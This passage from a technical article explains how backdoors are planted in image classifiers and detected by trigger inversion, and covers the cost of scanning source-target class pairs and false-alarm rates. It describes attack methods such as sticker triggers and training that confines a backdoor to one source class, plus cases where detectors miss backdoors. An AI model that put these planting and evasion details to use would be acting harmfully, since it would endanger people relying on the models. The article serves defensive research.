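# Detecting backdoors in classifiers with many classes: the cost of searching source-target pairs and the risk of shortlisting them

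## Backdoors, class pairs and trigger inversion

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker who plants a backdoor in it makes it assign pictures carrying a particular mark, the trigger, to a class the attacker chose, while it classifies all other pictures as it should. The first such attacks were published in 2017, according to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences. Nearly 60% of those defences work on a model after training, when a buyer or user has the finished product and wants to know whether it is safe to run. This check is manageable with ten classes but gets hard with a thousand, because the buyer does not know which class the attacker chose or which pictures the trigger works on, and must search for both.

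The classifiers are neural networks, which perform a long series of arithmetic steps using constants (the weights) learned from labelled examples. The last step produces one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network assigns the picture to the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit. An attacker who wants a stop sign classified as a speed-limit sign therefore needs a network in which the trigger raises the speed-limit logit above all the others.

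Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, put a backdoor in a network that finds American road signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They made copies of training photographs with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of the sign, relabelled the stickered stop signs as speed limits, and trained the network on the originals and the copies together. With a yellow square as the sticker, the network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. With a picture of a bomb or a flower, the figure was about 94%. They also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled a photograph of it a speed limit with 95% confidence. On signs without a sticker, the yellow-square network averaged 89.3% correct, compared with 90.0% for a network trained without the stickered copies.

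### Sources, targets and pairs

In this example, "stop" is the source class, the true class of the pictures the backdoor acts on, and "speed limit" is the target class, the class the backdoor makes the model assign to them. Together they form an ordered class pair, (s,t). The order matters because a sticker that makes the model read stop signs as speed-limit signs need not affect how it reads speed-limit signs. A model with K classes has K possible sources and K − 1 possible targets for each, so it has K(K − 1) pairs. That is 6 for the three kinds of sign above, 90 for the ten handwritten digits, and 1,806 for the 43 classes of the German Traffic Sign Benchmark, a standard dataset in this field.

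Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *UMD*, define an attack by its trigger and the set of class pairs it uses. No source may appear in the set twice, because a single trigger cannot send the same stop sign to two different classes. The common attacks then differ only in their sets:

| Attack | Class pairs in the set | Number of pairs when K = 43 |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | one target t, paired with every other class as source | 42 |
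| Source-specific | one target t, paired with one source class or a few | 1 for a single source |
| All-to-all | every class as a source, each with its own target, for example the next class on the list | 43 |

An all-to-one backdoor, which some papers call universal or global, works on inputs from any class, as when a sticker makes a classifier read any sign as a speed limit. A source-specific backdoor, also called label-specific, class-conditional or partial, works only on certain classes, as when the sticker affects only stop signs. Gu and colleagues tried the single-pair attack on handwritten digits for all 90 source-target pairs, and also an all-to-all attack in which each digit is read as the next one up. The backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of the marked digits in the single-pair attacks, and on 0.56% on average in the all-to-all attack. At least on an easy task, an attacker seems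 free to pick any pair, so a defender cannot rule pairs out in advance as impractical.

Keeping a backdoor to one source class takes some care. If the sticker appears only on stop signs during training, the network may learn to treat the sticker itself as evidence of a speed limit, whatever sign is underneath. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how test teams in a US intelligence research programme addressed this problem. When they built source-specific backdoors, they also put the trigger on pictures of other classes and left those pictures correctly labelled. The teams produced more than 19,000 models in total, about half of them backdoored.

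If attackers skip this step, the trigger can also work on classes other than the intended source. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) planted a backdoor from "automobile" to "truck" in models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger also made many of the models classify pictures from other classes as "truck", which they call collateral damage. The distinction between source-specific and all-to-one backdoors is therefore less sharp in a real network than in the table.

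### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free pictures that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered source-class pictures that the model assigns to the target class. Writing f for the model, y for a picture's true class and T(x) for the picture x with the trigger added:

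clean accuracy = Pr[ f(x) = y ]

attack success rate = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t, given that x belongs to a source class ]

The condition in the second line is easy to overlook. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, write the attack success rate as an average over test pictures in general, which suits an all-to-one backdoor. But if a 43-class sign model had a backdoor that always worked on stop signs and never on other signs, its success rate would be about 2.4% when averaged over equal numbers of pictures from the 42 non-target classes, so the backdoor would seem to have failed.

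An attacker needs both clean accuracy and attack success rate to be high. In the scenario of Gu and colleagues, the customer tests the delivered model on pictures held back from training and rejects it if its accuracy is too low. These pictures carry no stickers, so a backdoored model passes if its clean accuracy is high enough, but the backdoor is of little value to the attacker if its success rate is low. Wang, Yao and colleagues measured both numbers in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), using the 43-class sign data, an all-to-one backdoor and a small white square as the trigger. The attack success rate was 97.40%, and clean accuracy was 96.51% against 96.83% for a clean model, too small a drop for a customer to reject the model.

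Average accuracy can hide some of the damage a backdoor does. In Gu and colleagues' network with the yellow-square trigger, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, and in the version with the bomb trigger it fell to 76.3%. A customer might have noticed the drop by comparing each class's accuracy with that of a model without the backdoor, but customers usually have no such model.

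### What the defender has to work with

The defender has the full model, including its weights, and a small set of clean images. Abad and colleagues describe such a set as a standard assumption in the literature, but its size varies. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis used 100 labelled images per class. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, assume fewer than 20. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), which examines a model that relates images to text, uses about 1,000 unlabelled images from outside the model's subject matter.

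The defender has no training data to search for stickered photographs and no example of a triggered picture. The defender does not know whether the model has a backdoor, let alone its trigger, sources or target. Xiang, Xiong and Li also reasonably assume that the defender has no trustworthy model for the same task, since anyone who had one could use it instead. In the setting of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, the defender cannot retrain the model either, because there are generally too few clean pictures and the defender may lack the computing power.

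These assumptions fit ordinary practice fairly well. Companies pay others to train models or download models already trained, phone users run apps whose training data they will never see, and the data behind older systems may be lost. A defender in this position cannot wait for a triggered picture to appear, and so has to search for an input change that would activate the backdoor.

### Inverting a trigger

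Trigger inversion uses optimisation to carry out that search. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as models grew larger, but computationally heavy. The version Wang and colleagues introduced is the usual starting point.

Trigger inversion compares how large an overlay must be to push every input into a given class. In a clean traffic-sign model, a fixed overlay that makes every sign come out as a particular speed limit has to be large, because it must override the features of 42 other kinds of sign. In a model with an all-to-one backdoor, a small sticker is enough, because the attacker has trained the model to assign any sign carrying it to the target class. The smallest overlay that works for that class can be no larger than the attacker's own trigger. The defender therefore searches for the smallest working overlay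 for each class and checks whether one class needs a suspiciously small one.

For a candidate target t, the search begins with clean pictures from all the other classes. The overlay has two parts. The pattern Δ is a full-size picture that holds the trigger's colours. The mask m assigns each pixel a number between 0 and 1, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original there. Blending them into a picture x gives

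x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

where the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. At m = 0 the original pixel stays as it was, and at m = 1 the pattern covers it completely. A real sticker corresponds to a mask of zeros and ones, but allowing the values in between lets the optimiser adjust the mask in small steps. The same m and Δ apply to every picture.

The optimiser then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise, over the clean pictures,

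ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is the cross-entropy towards the target, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to class t. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The second term is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of all its entries, multiplied by a weight λ. For a mask of zeros and ones, the norm is the number of pixels covered, so a sticker of 4 by 4 pixels has norm 16. As in training, the optimisation uses gradient descent, but it changes the mask and pattern while the network's weights stay fixed.

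The result depends on the choice of λ. If λ is too large, the optimiser shrinks the mask until the pictures stop flipping to t, and if it is too small, they flip under a larger mask than necessary. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the run so that more than 99% of the pictures flip, and they report that detection is not sensitive to this exact threshold. When the run converges, the norm of the mask is the result for class t, and the search moves on to the next class.

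The recovered overlay may differ from the one the attacker used. On the 43-class sign model, the true trigger had norm 16, and inversion found one of norm 14.71 in the same place. On a face-recognition model, the true trigger had norm 576 and the recovered one 171. In two further models, which other researchers had backdoored with a method that targets particular neurons, the recovered triggers were several times smaller than the originals and in a different part of the picture. This does little harm to detection, since a smaller trigger makes the target class stand out more. A more serious limit is that the search finds only triggers that a small overlay can reproduce. TrojAI included triggers that tint the whole picture, like a photo filter, and Reese and colleagues note that these violate the assumption that a trigger is a compact patch.

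Other detectors vary the form of the trigger, the objective or the stopping rule. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis add a faint perturbation to each picture instead of blending in a patch, and stop once 80% of the pictures change class. *CLIP-Inspector* caps how far each pixel may change and optimises the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit. It still runs one optimisation for every candidate class, as *Neural Cleanse* did seven years earlier.

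### From mask sizes to a verdict

A model with K classes now has K mask sizes, and the defender must decide whether the smallest is abnormally small. Mask sizes vary from one model to another, so no fixed cut-off will do. Wang and colleagues instead compare the classes of one model with each other, using the median absolute deviation (MAD). They take the median of the mask sizes, work out how far each size lies from it, and take the median of those distances. The anomaly index of a class is then

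anomaly index = |mask size − median| ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. The method marks a class as a backdoor target only if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

Suppose a model with seven classes gives mask sizes of 15, 70, 76, 80, 84, 90 and 95. The median is 80, and the distances from it are 65, 10, 4, 0, 4, 10 and 15, whose median is 10. The class with size 15 gets an index of 65 ÷ (1.4826 × 10), or about 4.4, and the rule flags it. The class with size 70 gets about 0.7. The mean and standard deviation would work less well here, because the outlier would lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation.

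In Wang and colleagues' experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The rule assumes that most classes are clean, which isn't true of attacks with many targets. It can also flag natural triggers, which are small input changes that make an untampered model mistake one class for another.

### Which targets, and which sources?

The search described so far pools the pictures of all classes except t, as if every one of them were a source. A backdoor that works only on stop signs breaks that assumption. The optimiser must get more than 99% of the pooled pictures classified as t, but the attacker's sticker does this only for stop signs, so the other 41 classes still need a large mask. The true target's mask is therefore of ordinary size, and the anomaly index does not flag it.

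Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tested this on CIFAR-10, with 25 models for each kind of attack. When the backdoor had a single source class, *Neural Cleanse* at its default setting detected 36% of the models with a four-pixel trigger and 16% of those with a faint pattern over the whole picture. The same detector caught every model when the faint pattern worked on all nine non-target classes, so the low rates seem to be mainly due to the number of source classes, even though both patterns are unlike the stickers the method was designed for.

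The remedy is to invert a trigger for each class pair, using only pictures of the source class s and pushing them towards the target class t. Wang and colleagues proposed this themselves and used it to detect a single-pair backdoor in a digit model. The basic version of Xiang, Miller and Kesidis's pairwise detector caught 92% of the models in both single-source groups, counting a detection only if it named a correct pair. It raised no false alarms on 25 clean models.

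Searching every source-target pair takes many more inversions than searching once per target. For the 43-class sign model, the defender can run 43 inversions, which may well overlook a source-specific backdoor, or 1,806, which cover every pair. For a model with 1,000 classes, the figures are 1,000 and 999,000. Each inversion is a separate optimisation, and a defender who cannot run them all has to choose which source-target pairs to try.

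## How the cost of a full scan grows with the number of classes

A full scan runs trigger inversion to completion for every candidate. There are K candidates if the scan covers target classes and K(K − 1) if it covers source-target pairs. With pairs, ten times as many classes means roughly a hundred times as many inversions.

| Dataset the model is trained on | Classes (K) | Inversions, one per target | Inversions, one per pair |
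|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| ImageNet, a large photograph collection | 1,000 | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| YouTube Face, one class per person | 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |
| VGG Face, one class per person | 2,622 | 2,622 | 6,872,262 |

By these numbers, a pairwise scan of the YouTube Face model should take 1,282 times as much computation as a scan by target. Wang and colleagues give roughly the same estimate, writing that examining all pairs multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, who ran both kinds of scan, calculated that in theory they take the same amount. Both statements can be correct because they are based on different assumptions about how much computation a single inversion takes.

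### Counting the work inside an inversion

At each step of an inversion, the network computes its class scores for a set of clean pictures with the current trigger added. Back-propagation then calculates how a small change to each pixel of the trigger would alter those scores. These steps take up most of either scan's running time, so Xiang, Miller and Kesidis measure computation by the number of back-propagations.

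Suppose the defender has N clean pictures of each class and every inversion takes T steps. Inverting a trigger for one target uses the pictures of all K − 1 other classes, which they count as 2(K − 1)N back-propagations per step. For all K targets, the total is

K × T × 2(K − 1)N = 2(K − 1)NTK

Inverting a trigger for one pair uses only the N pictures of the source class, or 2N back-propagations per step. For all K(K − 1) pairs, the total is

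K(K − 1) × T × 2N = 2NTK(K − 1)

Scanning by target and scanning by pair take the same total number of back-propagations. For the 43-class sign model, with 10 pictures per class and 100 steps per inversion, a step processes 420 pictures for a target and 10 for a pair, but there are 42 times as many pairs as targets, so both scans need 1,806,000 back-propagations. On this count the scan by target is also quadratic in K, since each extra class adds a target to test and N pictures to every other test.

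A defender does not have to use every picture at every step, however. Let M be the number of pictures per step in an inversion for one target, and let the two kinds of inversion take different numbers of steps. Then

pairwise cost ÷ cost by target = (K − 1) × (N ÷ M) × (T for a pair ÷ T for a target)

If M is (K − 1)N and the numbers of steps are equal, the ratio is 1, as Xiang, Miller and Kesidis found. But optimisers often use a small random batch of pictures at each step. If both kinds of inversion use batches of the same size, M equals N and the ratio is K − 1, which is 42 for the sign model and 1,282 for YouTube Face. People who call the pairwise scan quadratic and the scan by target linear implicitly assume that an inversion takes the same amount of computation however many source classes it covers.

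### Why pairs cost more in large models

With many classes, the second assumption is usually more accurate, partly because testing a pair requires a minimum number of pictures. Flipping a single picture takes a much smaller change than flipping every picture of a class at once, and pairwise detection depends on this difference. With only one picture per class, inversion would find a small change for almost any pair, and the real backdoor would not stand out.

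Xiang, Miller and Kesidis tried 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100 pictures per class on their CIFAR-10 models with a four-pixel trigger. Detection exceeded 80% with 10 pictures and levelled off above 25. For UMD, which inverts a trigger for every pair, Xiang, Xiong and Li used 10 pictures per class to search for faint perturbations and 20 to search for patches. They found that UMD could work better with fewer than 10, as long as there was more than one.

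If ten pictures per class is a reasonable minimum, a pairwise scan of a 1,000-class model needs 10,000 clean pictures. An inversion for one target can use fewer pictures from each class, because an all-to-one trigger has to work on pictures from all the other classes together. If it uses one picture from each of the 999 other classes, and every inversion runs for the same number of steps, the pairwise scan takes 10 times as much computation as the scan by target. If 100 random pictures are enough for each target, the pairwise scan takes about 100 times as much.

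Small batches also use the hardware inefficiently. A graphics processor (GPU) handles many pictures in parallel, so a step on ten pictures takes far more than a hundredth as long as a step on a thousand. The defender can recover some of this lost efficiency by running as many pairs at once as the GPU's memory allows, each with its own trigger.

Each inversion in a pairwise scan needs fewer steps, because a trigger that only has to send automobiles to "truck" is easier to find than one that has to send all nine other classes there, especially if the attacker trained the backdoor on automobiles alone. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis timed both scans on the 25 CIFAR-10 models with a four-pixel, single-source backdoor, using an NVIDIA Tesla M60 GPU. Their pairwise scan ran 90 inversions in an average of 698 seconds per model, while *Neural Cleanse* ran 10 in an average of 912 seconds.

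That works out at about 7.8 seconds per pair and 91 seconds per target. The inversion for a target used nine times as many pictures but took nearly twelve times as long, which fits their explanation that it needs more steps. The comparison is an imperfect test of the formula because the two detectors look for different kinds of trigger. In some models, *Neural Cleanse* also could not flip enough pictures to certain targets, and those runs continued until the mask reached a preset maximum size. The pairwise detector never reached its own limit. The result shows that a pairwise scan is practical with ten classes, but gives little evidence about a thousand.

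### Hours, days and years

Wang and colleagues report that inversion on the YouTube Face model took 14.6 seconds per target on an NVIDIA Titan X GPU, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 targets. If each source-target pair also took 14.6 seconds, scanning all 1,644,806 pairs would take about 278 days.

The 278 days are only an illustration, because nobody timed this model's pairs in that experiment. A pair might well take less than 14.6 seconds, because it involves fewer pictures and an easier task. But for the pairwise scan to finish in the same 5.2 hours, each pair would have to take about 11 milliseconds on average, which is very little time for an optimisation with many steps, even with several pairs running side by side. On one GPU, the pairwise scan would probably take well over 5.2 hours and somewhat less than 278 days.

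The time a full scan takes also depends on the size of the images and the network. Wang and colleagues also examined two backdoored versions of a VGG Face model, and report that scanning every target class in such a model can take up to 17 days. They used a shortlist on these models instead of the full scan. The VGG Face model has about twice as many classes as the YouTube Face model, but the scan takes up to 78 times as long. Most of the difference comes from the time per target, which rises from 14.6 seconds to as much as 9.3 minutes. The VGG Face images measure 224 by 224 pixels instead of 55 by 47, and the network has 16 layers instead of 8, so every step requires much more arithmetic. At 9.3 minutes per pair, scanning all 6.9 million source-target pairs would take more than 120 years.

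Picture size also affects scan time in models with few classes. Xiang, Xiong and Li tested UMD on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a selection of ten ImageNet classes. Both have 90 pairs, but an Imagenette picture has 49 times as many pixels. A scan time taken from another model with the same number of classes could therefore be far off, so a defender should time a few inversions on the actual model and multiply their average by the number of pairs.

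Evaluating a detector multiplies the number of inversions further, because a detection rate is meaningful only if it comes from many models. In their main experiment on traffic signs, Xiang, Xiong and Li examined 100 backdoored and 10 clean models, and ran two inversion algorithms on each to cover both faint perturbations and patches. That comes to about 397,000 inversions. A pairwise scan of one ImageNet model with one algorithm would need two and a half times as many. This may partly explain why tests of pairwise detectors tend to stop at a few dozen classes.

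Inversions for different candidates are independent, so a defender can run them in parallel on many GPUs. A hundred Titan X cards would cut the hypothetical 278 days to less than three. But the total computation stays the same, and Wang and colleagues judged even the scan by target to be a burden for users with limited resources.

### Making each inversion cheaper

The other way to save time is to speed up the inversion. Tao, Shen and colleagues, in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), trace much of the difficulty to the product of mask and pattern in *Neural Cleanse*. The effect of changing the pattern at a pixel depends on the mask there, and vice versa. The optimiser can therefore settle on a trigger that no small adjustment improves, even though a much smaller trigger exists. It also tends to leave faint changes across much of the image. To measure their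 effect, Tao and colleagues took the optimiser's triggers for all 90 pairs of a CIFAR-10 model and removed the faintest changes until each trigger was as small as the one their own method found. The average success rate fell from about 66% to 40%.

Their method drops the mask and gives each pixel value two variables, p for brightening and q for darkening:

x′ = clip( x + 255 · ½(tanh p + 1) − 255 · ½(tanh q + 1) )

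Here x is the original value on a scale from 0 to 255, and "clip" keeps the result within that scale. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. When p is strongly negative, the brightening term is close to zero and stays there if p changes slightly. The same is true of q and the darkening term, so an unchanged pixel is a stable position for the optimiser. A penalty on the same kind of function, summed over the picture, pushes as many pixels as possible into this unchanged state.

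A single variable running from full darkening to full brightening would work less well, because "no change" would lie on the steepest part of the curve. Tao and colleagues tested this on the pair from "plane" to "dog" in a CIFAR-10 model. The trigger altered all 1,024 pixels of the picture with a single variable, but an average of 39 over ten runs with two.

They also compared optimisers on a clean ImageNet model, using 50 pictures of the source class for each inversion. They said testing every class pair was infeasible, so they picked eight at random. *Neural Cleanse* averaged about 9.2 minutes per pair and the new method about 4.3 minutes. An older method, which they adapted from attacks on single pictures, took between 14 and 18 hours per pair, and its triggers worked on at most 4% of new pictures. The choice of optimiser can thus change the time a scan takes by a factor of 200 or more.

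Even so, a faster optimiser does not reduce the number of pairs. Searching the ImageNet model's 999,000 pairs one after another would take about 17 years at 9.2 minutes each, and about 8 years at 4.3 minutes. The new method does not need exceptional hardware. On a desktop computer with a single GeForce GTX 1070 Ti, it took 5.4 minutes for a pair that had taken 4.3 minutes on the research server.

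The saving may also be smaller in actual detection, because the ImageNet runs were searches for natural triggers in a clean model. Tao and colleagues describe a simplified, faster version of their method that is good enough for natural triggers, but they found that planted ones need the full tanh version. When they put their optimiser into K-Arm, Shen and colleagues' detector, which concentrates on promising candidates as it runs, accuracy on one set of TrojAI models rose from 87% to 89%, but the average time per model also rose, from 292 to 320 seconds.

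### A complete scan can still miss the backdoor

The quality of the optimiser also affects what a scan can find. On the ImageNet pair from "gorilla" to "tench", *Neural Cleanse* altered more than 26,000 pixels, and its trigger worked on only 10% of new gorilla pictures. The new method altered 587 pixels, and its trigger worked on 50%. If an attacker had planted a backdoor on a pair like this, the older optimiser might have returned a large, weak trigger similar to those for clean pairs. This is an inference, since the model had no backdoor.

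Stronger evidence comes from tests on WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image. Tao and colleagues scanned the four models published by WaNet's inventors with both optimisers, using the usual rule that an anomaly index above 2 indicates a backdoor.

| Dataset of the WaNet model | Anomaly index with *Neural Cleanse* | Anomaly index with the new optimiser |
|---|---|---|
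| Handwritten digits | 1.51 | 3.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.74 | 2.25 |
| German traffic signs | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| CelebA, faces | 1.03 | 3.04 |

*Neural Cleanse* missed all four backdoors, and the new optimiser caught all four. The older optimiser's trigger for the true target was about as large as its triggers for the other classes. These results show that a scan can try every candidate and still fail because the inversion for the right one went badly, though four models are too few to estimate a detection rate and the index for CIFAR-10 is only just above the threshold. So when a shortlist misses a backdoor, it makes sense to check whether a full scan with the same optimiser would have found it.

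Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis, the other main approach in the TrojAI programme, which avoids inversion by looking for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running any pictures through it. It is fast and does not require a separate optimisation for each class pair. But it works best on smaller models for which reference sets are available, and is much less effective on large, complex networks, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Inversion is therefore hard to avoid on the networks where each inversion takes the most computation.

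### Would divide and conquer help?

Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the extra computation for searching source-target pairs from a factor of K to a factor of log K. They do not describe the algorithm, but in a natural version, the defender splits the possible source classes for a given target into two halves and inverts a trigger for each half. The defender then splits the half with the smaller trigger and repeats the process until one class remains.

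In YouTube Face, each target has 1,282 possible sources, and searching them takes up to 11 rounds of two inversions each. All targets together need at most 28,226 inversions instead of 1.6 million. At 14.6 seconds per inversion, that would take just under five days rather than 278.

The saving from halving relies on every inversion taking about the same amount of computation. If computation instead grows with the number of pictures, as in the count by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, the first round takes as much as an ordinary inversion for that target, the next round half as much, and so on. Together, the rounds take almost twice as much computation as a scan by target. Trying every pair takes the same amount as a scan by target on that count, so halving would be slower than trying every pair.

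A bigger difficulty is deciding which half contains the source. Laboratories use a similar method when they pool blood samples. One infected sample turns the whole pool positive, so a negative result clears everyone in it. Pooled trigger inversion behaves in the opposite way, because the trigger has to work on every class in the pool. Write m(S,t) for the size of the smallest trigger that sends all pictures from a set of classes S to the target t. A trigger that works on all of S also works on each class in it, so

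m(S,t) ≥ m(u,t) for every class u in S

Suppose the backdoor works only on stop signs. The half that contains stop signs also contains about 20 other kinds of sign, and its trigger must be large enough to work on the hardest of those. The half without stop signs needs a trigger of about the same size, and may need a smaller one if its signs resemble the target. Trigger size therefore gives the defender no good reason to choose the half with stop signs. The backdoor shows up clearly only when stop signs are tested on their own, so the defender has to test every class separately to find it reliably.

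The signal gets even weaker with more classes. In the first split for YouTube Face, the true source is one of 641 people in its half and supplies about 0.16% of the pictures. *Neural Cleanse* requires more than 99% of the pictures to flip, so the optimiser could leave this person out and still succeed. Lowering the requirement would not help, because a small trigger could then succeed by flipping scattered pictures that were already close to the target. The method would need an objective that gives a good score when one whole class flips and the others do not.

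It would also have to choose correctly in every round. If each choice is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of making 11 correct choices in a row is about 57%. The odds might be better if there is collateral damage, meaning the trigger also works on classes similar to the source, because the trigger then affects more of the pool. An attacker can limit this effect by training the model to correctly classify inputs from other classes that carry the trigger, as the TrojAI test teams did.

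Wang and colleagues left the evaluation of their divide-and-conquer suggestion to future work. Xiang, Xiong and Li noted in 2023 that even the pairwise version of *Neural Cleanse* had not been adequately evaluated on datasets more complicated than handwritten digits. Digits would be a weak test of divide and conquer because each target has only nine possible sources, and repeatedly halving them takes up to eight inversions, one fewer than trying all nine.

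## Why comparing thousands of pairs raises false alarms

A pairwise scan of a 1,000-class model produces 999,000 trigger sizes. Even if a defender could run every inversion instantly, they would still have to judge whether the smallest trigger comes from a backdoor. A clean model also has a smallest trigger, and it tends to be smaller when there are more pairs, so a size that would stand out among 90 pairs may be ordinary among 999,000.

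Let α be the chance that a detector wrongly flags a given pair of a clean model. If the pairs are independent, so that the result for one pair carries no information about the others, the chance of flagging at least one of n pairs is

1 − (1 − α)^n

A model is classified as backdoored if even one pair is flagged. The table shows the chance of this happening to a clean model when α = 0.001, and the α that would keep that chance at 5%.

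| Classes | Pairs | Chance of flagging a clean model if α = 0.001 | α needed for a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9% | 1 in 1,755 |
| 43 | 1,806 | 84% | 1 in 35,200 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | practically 100% | 1 in 19.5 million |

In a real network the pairs are not independent, because a class that is easy to reach from one source is often easy to reach from others. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) lists the trigger sizes for all 90 pairs of an untampered CIFAR-10 model. The nine triggers towards "dog" average 46 in size, and the nine towards "ship" average 74.

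Dependence of this kind makes a false alarm less likely in any given model, but more pairs are wrongly flagged when one occurs. In the extreme case, all 42 pairs with the same target would cross the threshold together or not at all. Testing a 43-class model would then amount to 43 comparisons instead of 1,806, and the chance of a false alarm would be about 4% instead of 84%. The average number of wrongly flagged pairs would still be 1.8 per model, because each alarm would flag 42 pairs. For real models, the chance of a false alarm probably lies between 4% and 84%.

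### A test for the largest of many values

Xiang, Miller and Kesidis account for the number of pairs in their test. For each pair, their detector computes r = 1 ÷ the size of the perturbation it has found, so a suspiciously small perturbation gives a suspiciously large r. Very large perturbations give an r near zero and hardly affect the result.

The detector next estimates how r varies among pairs without a backdoor. If the attacker chose only one target class, at most K − 1 pairs can involve the backdoor, one for each possible source. The detector therefore sets aside the K − 1 largest values of r and keeps the other (K − 1)². With ten classes, it sets aside 9 values and keeps 81.

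To the remaining values it fits a Gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities with a long tail on the right. An ordinary fit would make that tail too short, since some of the values set aside may be perfectly innocent. The fit therefore allows for the cut. If r_min is the smallest value set aside, g the Gamma density and G(r) the probability of a value below r, each remaining value has the density

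g(r) ÷ G(r_min), for r below r_min

The detector chooses the Gamma curve that makes the remaining values most likely under this formula and then uses the full curve, including the part above r_min.

Finally, it takes the largest value of all, r_max, and calculates how often the largest of K(K − 1) innocent values would be at least that large:

p = 1 − G(r_max)^(K(K − 1))

If p is below 0.05, the detector reports a backdoor and identifies the pair that produced r_max. The formula treats the pairs as independent. Suppose 1 innocent value in 10,000 exceeds r_max. With ten classes, p is about 0.9%, so the detector reports a backdoor. With 43 classes, p is about 17%, so the detector reports none, even though the trigger is equally unusual for a single pair.

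When Xiang, Miller and Kesidis fitted the curve to all 90 values instead of setting some aside, detection of single-source backdoors fell from 92% to 48% for the four-pixel trigger and to 44% for the faint pattern over the whole picture. The backdoor's own values had stretched the curve's tail, which made the backdoor look normal.

On their 25 clean CIFAR-10 models, the test raised fewer false alarms than expected. A threshold of 0.2 should have flagged about five models, but the main version flagged none. The p-values averaged 0.59 instead of the 0.5 that an exact test would give. They explain that few values fell in the tail of the fitted curve, so the Gamma distribution fit slightly poorly, which happened to make false alarms less likely.

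The test is not guaranteed to err on the safe side with more classes, because it then depends on a part of the curve much further from the data. The fit uses values up to r_min, and about one pair in K lies above that point. With ten classes, the fit covers the lower 90% of values, and a 5% test uses a threshold that only 1 value in 1,755 exceeds. Values above that threshold are about 175 times rarer than values above r_min. With 1,000 classes, the fit covers the lower 99.9%, but only about 5 values in 100 million exceed the threshold, which makes them nearly 20,000 times rarer than values above r_min.

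Nobody could realistically check the curve that far out. Only about one in 20 clean 1,000-class models would have a value that extreme, so observing ten of them would take full pairwise scans of about 200 models. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis mention that an exponential or inverse Gaussian curve could replace the Gamma. Curves that agree closely over most of the data can still differ by large factors at a tail probability of 5 in 100 million, so a p-value for a model of this size would depend heavily on which curve is used.

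### The threshold in Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* uses the same threshold, an anomaly index of 2, however many classes the model has. Wang and colleagues justify it on the grounds that a value with an index above 2 has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. This holds for a single value from a normal distribution, but the detector tests the smallest of K values. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values have an index above 2 on the low side, which would be about 29 of the 1,283 classes in the YouTube Face model.

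Wang and colleagues found 23 wrongly flagged classes in their backdoored version of that model, in addition to the true target. The normal distribution probably doesn't explain this number, even though it is close to 29. It would also give about 29 flagged classes in the clean version, where every class had an index below 2. Perhaps training on the stickered pictures also made some other classes easier to reach.

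Mask sizes cannot be normal in any case, because they cannot fall below zero. Even a class with a mask of size zero has an index of only

median ÷ (1.4826 × MAD)

so if the MAD is more than about a third of the median, no class can reach 2 on the low side. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the distribution is asymmetric, and cite later work in support of using the MAD anyway. How often the rule misfires thus depends on the shape of the distribution in each model, and only tests on clean models can settle it.

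Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, ran such tests on both detectors. They trained ten clean models per dataset and scanned each five times with different random starting points. The third column below shows how *Neural Cleanse* would perform if mask sizes were normal and independent. The pairwise detector uses the Gamma curve, and its default threshold should give 5% false alarms.

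| Dataset | Classes | *Neural Cleanse*, expected false alarms | *Neural Cleanse*, observed | Pairwise detector, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 21% | 28% | 38% |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 63% | 38% | 58% |
| TinyImageNet, first 40 classes | 40 | 60% | 90% | 0% |

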